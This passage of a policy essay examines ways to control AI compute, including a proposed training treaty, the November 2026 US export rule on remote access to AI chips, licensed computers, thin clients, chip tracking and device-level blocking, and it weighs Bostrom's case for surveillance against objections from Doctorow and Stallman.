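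Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful abilities that more advanced AI might have, giving up the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak sensitive information. A government could also abuse its powers over AI infrastructure and researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison will convince people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting new government powers now in return for protection against a distant danger.

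They also concede that keeping the chips leaves the coalition exposed to a sudden withdrawal. If a country with 100,000 H100s in monitored facilities expelled the inspectors, it could do 10^26 operations, a hundred times the banned amount, in about 29 days at the assumed rate. They estimate that the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips, because people could then go on using present AI models and the treaty would be more likely to be accepted. If a country did withdraw and start a banned project, the coalition would rely on diplomacy and sanctions, and then on any other means its members had of disrupting the project.

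No government is close to accepting all this. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet, and they propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence between countries.

### Whether a halt requires a ban on open weights

The treaty restricts training but leaves existing models in use, which offers a different approach to the dispute over open weights. In November 2026 danielms, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that stopping frontier development does not require banning open weights. Copying a model spreads it to more people but does not make it more capable. Making a better one has so far taken another large training run, which needs chips that inspectors can find. A government could therefore halt frontier development without removing the models people have already downloaded.

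Open weights give a developer a head start, because anyone who downloads a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train can carry on training it. Any law that limits training operations has to specify whether the earlier ones count towards the total. If they don't count, the developer could add 9 × 10^23 operations and stay under a limit of 10^24.

A halt to training also does little about harm from existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring could run a very large open-weight model. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control running as well as training, which would be more invasive. Their treaty is meant to come into force before anyone trains such a model.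 The argument that open weights can stay legal is therefore convincing for dangers from future models, but much weaker for dangers from models that people can already download.

### Customer checks in US law

US law has addressed a much narrower problem, foreigners renting computing power. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to do this. Heim and colleagues saw the requirement as a first step and recommended extending it to American customers who train at frontier scale, because a domestic developer could also produce a dangerous model.

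The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That ended the legal basis for requiring reports of large training runs. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which stayed in force, but the department had not completed a rule under that order either.

Members of Congress tried to deal with the rental problem through export law. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict the remote use of controlled technology, including AI chips, as well as its shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce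 it.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted without the new law. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the remote-access rule of 16 November as an interim final rule, which is binding at once, although the agency takes comments and may revise it afterwards. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

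The rule restricts who may rent large amounts of computing power and does not monitor programs generally. The new limit would not apply to a Canadian company that rented 50,000 chips to train a model for its own use, however dangerous the model might be. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips. Its term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors refers to the data-centre chips that companies already use, not to a system of the kind that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

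The rule responds to a shift in chip sales towards Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened controls on sales to China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries.

#### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

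The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that the sender knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

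A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it performs about half as many operations, so its score is almost the same. The limit is 12,000,000, so 758 H100s together exceed it. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s would also exceed it.

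That is far more than the 16 chips in the treaty draft. A company that rented 750 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 39 days and complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months. But the limit is strict by the standards of earlier export policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

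The count covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads, even if the only link between them is digital. A Chinese company could not get round the limit by spreading one training run over three connected sites with 700 chips each, but it might by running a separate job at each of three unconnected sites. It could not combine those jobs into one large model as easily, but it could still train three smaller models or test ideas for a larger one.

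#### What sellers and data centres must check

The rule turns this limit into a kind of two-layer know-your-customer check. Suppose an American company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway. The seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding the question.

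The checks extend past the company that signs the rental contract. If a Norwegian software firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that use also counts, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). This part of the rule comes closest to checking what a program is for, but the information has to come from contracts, ownership records and questions to customers. The requirement doesn't involve examining the programs on the chips, and an intermediary that lied convincingly about its clients could be hard to catch.

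Obligations continue after the sale. Suppose the data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, about 11.1 million TPP, and later agrees to provide another 100. The total rises to nearly 12.7 million, and the data centre now needs a licence even though its chips arrived long before. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the requirement when their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that sellers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this.

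Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that the term covers amounts above the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

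#### Exemptions and other provisions

Section 744.24 does not apply if a data centre provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. This distinction is hard to enforce because a recommender system and a chatbot can use the same chips, so anyone relying on the exemption has to know what a customer is running.

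The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. A restricted company could therefore rent more computing power from a site in Texas than from one in Malaysia without triggering this requirement, though other laws might stop it. This gap is odd if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train, but it does keep the activity where US authorities could investigate it most easily.

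The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are not exempt from section 744.24. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports.

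The bureau's new rule tightens control over the chips used to make advanced models. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on exports of model weights, which was never enforced.

### The dispute over legal authority

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau controls exports of goods, software and technology. An engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia can use its chips without their leaving Malaysia. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to restrict remote access. The firm concludes that it is unclear whether the bureau has the authority to impose every part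 of the new rule.

Section 744.24 partly answers this objection by attaching the licence requirement to the chips rather than to the rental service. If a data centre abroad starts to use its chips for a prohibited purpose, the rule treats the change as a transfer of the chips within that country, and the bureau has long regulated such transfers. This reasoning is strongest for chips shipped after 19 November, because the sender can find out about the requirement before shipping them.

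The justification for requiring a licence is much weaker when a data centre has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company for years. The chips have not moved and their use has not changed, yet the operator must obtain a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from.

The bureau's partial answer is that an October 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a restricted company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, some rental arrangements were unlawful from the start, and the bureau says the companies involved should report themselves. The National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban that will surprise many of the companies it affects, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention remote use. Even if the bureau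 is right, its reading would not cover a large data centre where restricted companies rent thousands of chips but use less than half of the total.

The government may also be divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres must have their licences.

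## The case for controlling every capable computer

The argument for controlling every capable computer concerns dangerous programs that would not need a data centre. It has five premises:

1. Someone could cause a catastrophe with a program that runs on a computer many people own.
2. A few of those owners would do it, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.
3. Inspectors who watch only large data centres would not see the program running.
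4. Once the program had done its work, nobody could contain the damage.
5. No narrower precaution, such as guarding the other things an attacker needs, would be enough.

If all of this is true, preventing the catastrophe means controlling every computer that could run the program. Even small gaps matter. Suppose a billion people own such a computer and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, would misuse it. Controls on 99% of the machines would still leave about ten of those people free to act, and more if the others went looking for an uncontrolled machine.

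Whether ordinary computers are powerful enough depends on the hardware and perhaps on the danger. Narrower precautions might also be enough in some cases. Someone who designs a pathogen on a home computer still has to make it, so a government could guard the supply of DNA instead of controlling computers. The argument is stronger for attacks on computer networks, which need no special materials, although the owners of those networks can repair weaknesses in advance.

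### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in the 1930s how to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear research would only have delayed the spread of the secret, and no government could have collected all the glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

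Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

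Bostrom considers restricting materials and instruments, but thinks this fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Computers are so widespread that they are closer to glass than to uranium. Nobody can block one particular use of glass, but licensed devices are an attempt to do that with computers while leaving them in people's homes.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" for dangers of this kind. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The authorities wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption, because they could watch people type. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than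 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of the cost in 2019. He did expect the system to become affordable soon, and thought that savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

He does not recommend building it, and he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global government, but he reaches no overall verdict because he did not weigh the disadvantages, which include helping despots stay in power. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, also acknowledges this limit.

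In practice Bostrom would start with partial measures. One is to have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anybody buy a machine, a form of hosted-only access for biology. He doesn't propose locks on computers. Such locks would reveal far less about people's lives than a freedom tag, but they would need the same nearly complete coverage, including abroad. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The comparison suits software because a stolen model can cross a border in minutes and run on any unlocked computer on the other side.

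### How a licensed computer would work

Suppose a law required every new computer above a certain speed to have an online licence. Phones and games consoles already contain many of the necessary parts, and the process might go like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer seals a secret number, called a private key, inside the processor. The chip can sign messages with this key, but no program can read it. The manufacturer gives the regulator a matching public key, which is enough to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.
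2. When the owner turns the computer on, a short program fixed permanently in the chip checks that the next piece of software has an approved publisher's signature. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system, which checks each application. Without a valid signature, the software does not start.
3. The chip records a fingerprint of each piece, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
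4. The computer contacts a licence server, which sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints. This step is remote attestation, and the random number stops an owner from replaying an answer that the chip gave before someone changed the software.
5. If the fingerprints match the server's approved list, the server sends back a licence that works only on that chip and lasts, say, seven days.
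6. The computer renews the licence in the background. If it can't, it stops when the seven days are up, or keeps only a few basic functions.

If officials discovered that an approved program was dangerous, they could take it off the list, and within seven days every licensed computer would either drop the program or stop working. A one-day licence would work faster but leave less time to fix network failures. The chip would also need a clock that its owner could not turn back, or the owner could keep an old licence from expiring.

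Under this design, an approved program could still load the stolen 140-gigabyte model described earlier, because a weights file is data rather than a program. The rules would therefore also have to require signatures on large model files and stop approved programs from running unsigned ones. Programmers are even harder to accommodate, because writing software means running code that nobody has signed yet. A regulator could issue special licences to developers, but it would then have to decide who counts as a developer.

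### How a mandated thin client would work

A thin client avoids much of this because it has very little to lock. When the user turns it on, it starts one fixed program, which opens an encrypted connection to a remote server. The device sends keystrokes and clicks, and the server returns a compressed picture of the screen. The manufacturer would give it a weak processor and perhaps four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the stolen model even in its compressed 35-gigabyte form.

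| | Licensed computer | Mandated thin client |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Normal until the licence lapses | Almost none |
| Delay | None from the licence, since programs run locally | Every action makes a trip to the server and back |
| Privacy | The licence server learns which software is on the machine, but files can stay there | The server's operator holds the files and could record everything the user does |
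| Failure of the centre | Computers stop as their licences lapse | Every device stops at once |

The delay depends partly on distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each response, plus the time needed to compress and decode the picture. Someone writing a letter wouldn't notice the delay, but a musician playing along with other people might.

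The designs differ most when the centre fails. Suppose it goes down for two days. If licensed computers have seven-day licences and renew them every night, each has at least six days left when the failure begins, so they all keep working. If they renew only on the last day, about two in seven stop before the service returns. With thin clients, everybody immediately loses access to their programs and files.

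The thin client is the stronger design for enforcement, but somebody still has to decide which programs the server may run. Moving a program from a desk to a data centre lets an operator watch it, but the operator may still not understand what it is for.

### Hardware that demands a proof

A signature shows who approved a program but not whether the program is safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to replace the approver's opinion with a mathematical proof. Society would agree on a formal specification, an exact statement of what software must and must not do. Developers would supply each program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid.

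This could work because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines for one large library of mathematics. An AI system could write both the program and the proof without anyone having to trust it, as long as it didn't write the checker. The law would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model then couldn't use it on that hardware in a way that broke the specification. If a chip detected tampering, it would erase its secret keys. The proposal acknowledges that attackers might trigger this mechanism to disable other people's machines.

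Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and dangerous biological laboratories, then AI chips and the factories that make them. They concede that some of the necessary components don't exist yet. People have proved important properties of seL4, a small operating system core, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". The two are counting on AI to make such proofs routine.

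They expect that powerful approved programs will mostly not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Developers would first have to turn what a model has learned into ordinary code. Until they did, such hardware would reject today's leading AI models. It would also reject almost all everyday software, since very little of it comes with a proof.

A proof also guarantees only what the specification covers. The rule that users need valid credentials to log in to a computer is fairly easy to state formally, but nobody knows how to state formally that a program must not help to cause a catastrophe. For example, a program that provably never connects to a network could still display instructions for making a pathogen.

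Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof of safety is the only reliable basis for control. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a rule that allowed only proven software would also exclude many safe programs.

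### Licences for AI chips

Researchers have done more practical work on data-centre chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They proposed a secure module on each AI chip that would let it operate only with an up-to-date licence. They found that much of the technology was already on the market but would need strengthening to resist skilled attackers with physical access to the chip. The same month, researchers at RAND, another think tank, examined a licence that owners would have to renew and a limit on which other chips a chip could connect to at high speed. The limit would stop buyers from assembling large clusters.

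Congress has considered a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and concerns where exported chips are, not what they run. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The same article says the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows from the committee's text that this could be as simple as periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who expects the auditors can move smuggled chips before the visit. The department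 would also study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The most demanding option is to make chips answer a signal, called a ping. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, whatever its owner claims, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves little, since a congested network can also cause one.

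The chip industry has given conflicting answers on whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment.

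Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The law would help the government find out if a chip meant for Malaysia had gone to China. It would take two further, much larger decisions to extend the law to a licence that controls what a chip may do, and to cover everyone's computers rather than only exported AI chips.

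### Machines that already refuse some jobs

#### Banknotes

Many colour copiers detect a pattern of five small circles found on many countries' banknotes, and will not copy a page that has it. Since 2003 Adobe's image editor Photoshop has included banknote-detection software supplied by a group of central banks. Manufacturers take part voluntarily.

The checks had not ended counterfeiting with office equipment by 2014, when the US Secret Service said that nearly 60% of the counterfeit money it had recovered in the country that year came from inkjet and laser printers. Nobody knows how much more counterfeiting there would have been without the checks.

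#### 3D printers

In May 2026, New York passed the first law requiring 3D printers to block gun parts. A panel of experts is to set standards for software that would compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject close matches (Los Angeles Times, *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*, 2026). The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel finds the technology isn't ready. The state could then act against companies that sell printers without the software, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026).

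California's law, signed on 26 September, is more conditional. Its sales restriction depends on ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishing a standard for the blocking technology. The state's Department of Justice would then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible. If so, it would have two years to issue rules, and the restriction would begin a year after that. If the department decided in July 2027, when it must start checking for a standard, and took the full two years, the restriction would start in mid-2030. If ASTM publishes nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the requirement may never take effect, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026).

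Neither state has results yet. In the trade publication article *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) says reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as ordinary parts. A model of a hand drill, for instance, looks something like a gun. If the software lets the drill through, gun designers can make their parts look more like drills.

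#### DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order DNA from a company or make it on their own benchtop synthesiser. Responsible companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. When they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, the head of one such company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that Congress should make screening compulsory, because a company that skips it can win the orders that others turn down.

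On 5 November 2026 the US government took a step in that direction. Its new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days. It doesn't cover researchers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap. A Senate bill from January would make all gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

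Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The new policy covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), and Esvelt warns that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them, 王 reports. Gammack says AI adds to the problem because it can redesign a sequence to no longer resemble the original but keep its dangerous function.

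A federal standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026 therefore asked companies to catch sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to do this still had not appeared eleven days before that date.

#### Why programs are harder to recognise than banknotes

Banknotes are about the easiest objects for a machine to recognise. Central banks design them and can add a mark for machines to detect. There are few designs, and a forgery must resemble one of them to fool a shopkeeper. Gun parts and dangerous DNA are harder to recognise, because many harmless objects are shaped like gun parts and many different DNA sequences can do the same damage.

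A dangerous program need not have any distinctive features. Someone with a stolen model could retrain it slightly or round off its weights, which would change almost every number in the file but leave the model able to do much the same job. A list of forbidden fingerprints would miss the new file. Even perfect recognition of the file would not settle whether to block it, because the same model may help one user defend a network and another attack it.

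The licensed computer described above gets round this by running only approved programs, so it doesn't need to recognise bad ones. A copier that worked the same way would refuse to copy any page until an official had approved it, and most people would find the copier useless. Approval works better for software because millions of people use the same few programs, but it would put the greatest burden on people who write their own.

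### Machines already sold

California's law exempts 3D printers that people already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). The federal DNA policy covers only new synthesisers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require them to. These exemptions are understandable, because manufacturers can't add a sealed key to a chip that is already in someone's home, and owners can decline a software update.

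Computers would present the same problem on a much larger scale. If people replace them every five years at an even rate, a fifth of the old machines go each year, so about 60% remain two years after the rule begins. Of the 1,000 dangerous owners in the earlier example, about 600 would still have an unlocked computer. At that rate, the last old machine would be gone after five years. If instead a random fifth of the remaining old machines is replaced each year, about a third would still be in use after five years. People planning to misuse their computers would also keep them the longest.

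A government could speed up the replacement of old computers by paying people to hand them in, or by making internet providers refuse connections from unlicensed computers. The second measure would persuade most people to upgrade, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a stolen model offline. To remove the remaining old machines, the government would have to make it illegal to own them, and search for them. A similar search in Bostrom's story about glass fails to find every piece.

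The delay matters because, as Bostrom points out, a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while a system of control takes years to build. One could therefore build the system early and leave most of its powers unused. For computers, this would mean selling machines with sealed keys and licence checks now, and approving every program until a specific danger appeared. Owners would notice almost nothing at first. But a later government could start refusing licences without replacing any machines, and Bostrom describes building a system like this as a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

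## The case against controlling general-purpose computers

People who oppose locks on computers usually accept that some programs are dangerous. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, expects that some will "even freak me out". The opponents' case has three premises. First, a computer that runs every program except a banned one must carry software that overrules its owner. Second, this software does more harm than the programs it stops. Third, laws against harmful acts, together with stronger defences, protect people well enough without such software.

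### Why a computer is more like a wheel than a car

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) compares two requests a legislature might receive. One is to ban hands-free phones in cars. Lawmakers may or may not support the ban, but a car without the phone is still a car. The other is to do something about wheels, because bank robbers escape on them. Lawmakers would refuse, even if robberies were widespread, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers.

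Doctorow thinks lawmakers mistake a program for a removable feature, so a request for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds modest to them. Deleting the spreadsheet program doesn't meet the request, because the owner can install another one or write one in a web browser's scripting language. The manufacturer has to add software that watches what the owner runs and blocks spreadsheets, and then has to keep the owner from removing it. Doctorow therefore describes a games console or similar "appliance" as a complete computer with spyware on it, rather than a simpler machine. His best example is Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs. The software shut down programs that tried to read the songs and made the computer give its owner false information about which files and programs were on it.

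Not every such system is spyware. Sony hid its software, but a phone maker can tell customers that the phone runs only approved apps, and a signature check at start-up doesn't have to report anything. The weaker premise, that some part of the machine must refuse its owner's commands, still holds.

Doctorow also thinks such locks fail. A film company that encrypts its films must hide the key inside the player, then stop people who find it from using or sharing it. A 1996 copyright treaty led countries to outlaw much of that use and sharing, but copying kept getting easier. Honest buyers put up with the locks, while others downloaded a version that one skilled person had unlocked. Licensed computers would have the same weakness wherever the flaw was in software, because anyone could copy the patch that unlocked them. The locks would work better if breaking one meant opening a chip in a laboratory,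 since attackers would have to repeat that work on each machine.

### Who gives the computer its orders

The programmer Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, objects mainly to the transfer of authority. In 2002 he used the name "treacherous computing" for a plan the industry called "trusted computing". The machine he describes in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* closely resembles the licensed computer described earlier, but its programs also control which documents will open. He also mentions a bill of the time that would have kept old computers off the internet.

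Stallman worries most that whoever controls a computer can change its rules after people have come to depend on it. Suppose a manager emails an employee an order to shred audit documents. Today the employee can forward it to a reporter. In his scenario, the reporter's computer would not open the message, or the message would expire before anyone could use it as evidence. He does not object to encryption itself, and he recommends GPG, a free program for encrypting messages, because recipients can do anything with a message once they have decoded it.

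Stallman has revised his view of the danger as the technology has changed. In 2015 he wrote that the security chip in ordinary PCs had failed as a basis for remote attestation and was harmless, even useful for checking whether an intruder had altered the system. By 2022 a newer version of the chip supported attestation properly, and Google was using a similar check on Android phones. Some banking apps now won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because it fails that check, so people who choose to install it may lose access to their bank's app. A voluntary feature can become hard to refuse in this way without any law requiring it, though this case affects few people and the banks may be right to want the check.

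### Limits that already exist

Supporters of control can point out that governments and companies already limit computing without inspecting every computer. They usually cite export rules and phone app stores, which are replies to different parts of the case against control.

An export rule keeps certain chips from certain buyers but doesn't restrict what other owners can run on them, so it doesn't require a solution to Doctorow's wheel problem. Hosted-only access doesn't require one either, because the developer owns the server and controls what it runs. Stallman dislikes this arrangement and has urged people not to do their own computing on someone else's server, but his advice to users gives no reason to think the control would fail. The first premise is therefore no obstacle to the narrow regimes, unless a regulator puts the monitoring inside the chips themselves.

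Phones contain the supervising layer, and most owners seem content with it, which counts against the idea that people could never live with one. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a compulsory version, because people choose to buy phones, as companies choose to buy thin clients. The comparison is also limited because an app store does its job even if some bad software gets through.

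### Whether the supervising layer does more harm than it prevents

Doctorow illustrates what such software can do with the case of a school district near Philadelphia that gave its students laptops with hidden monitoring software. The district photographed students thousands of times, including at home, asleep and undressed. This was indefensible, but one bad case doesn't show that supervision does more harm than it prevents.

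In the copyright disputes the comparison was easy, because the locks protected only the income of film and record companies. Doctorow calls those disputes a minor skirmish and expects other industries to make more serious demands. One of his examples is a radio whose software determines what it transmits. Its owner could load a different program and turn it from a baby monitor into a device that interferes with air traffic control. The US telecoms regulator once asked for comments on whether such radios should have locks. A program that could help to kill millions of people would be a far better reason for a lock than any of these, but Doctorow argues that bans on programs will be "wholly ineffective" however good the reason for them.

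If he is right about that, the second premise follows, since a useless lock has only drawbacks. But a lock that some people get past can still be useful. Suppose a lock stops 900 of the 1,000 dangerous owners in the earlier example. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls from about 10% to about 1%. If each attempt is nearly certain to succeed, the lock achieves almost nothing, because the remaining 100 owners are more than enough to cause a catastrophe. So partial control is most useful against attacks that are difficult even with the program, and least useful against the easy catastrophes that the argument for universal control is about.

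A government could also avoid most of the harm by confining the layer to specialised AI chips, as the proposals for licensed data-centre chips would. A component that checks a licence or counts operations on those chips can work without reading anyone's letters, and laptops would be unaffected. The strictest opponents would still object. The GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* classes a computer as disloyal if its processor runs software that can communicate with the manufacturer remotely, unless the owner can disable it. A licensed AI chip would fail this test by design. But its owner is usually a company with thousands of chips, and that company's loss of control is closer to a factory's duty to admit inspectors than to surveillance of a person at home.

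This reply supports monitoring data centres but not locking home computers, and the boundary between the two is not entirely clear. In October 2023, US export rules set a performance limit low enough to cover the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sold to gamers. If dangerous programs come to run on cards like that, a regulator will have to extend the controls to people's homes or accept that they will miss those programs.

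### Conduct, code and resilience

Doctorow wants ways to reduce the harm of general-purpose computers "without recourse to spyware", according to a summary of the talk in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, but he leaves the details to others. The lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras supplied some of the details in a July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He opposed proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models and argued that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". He is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

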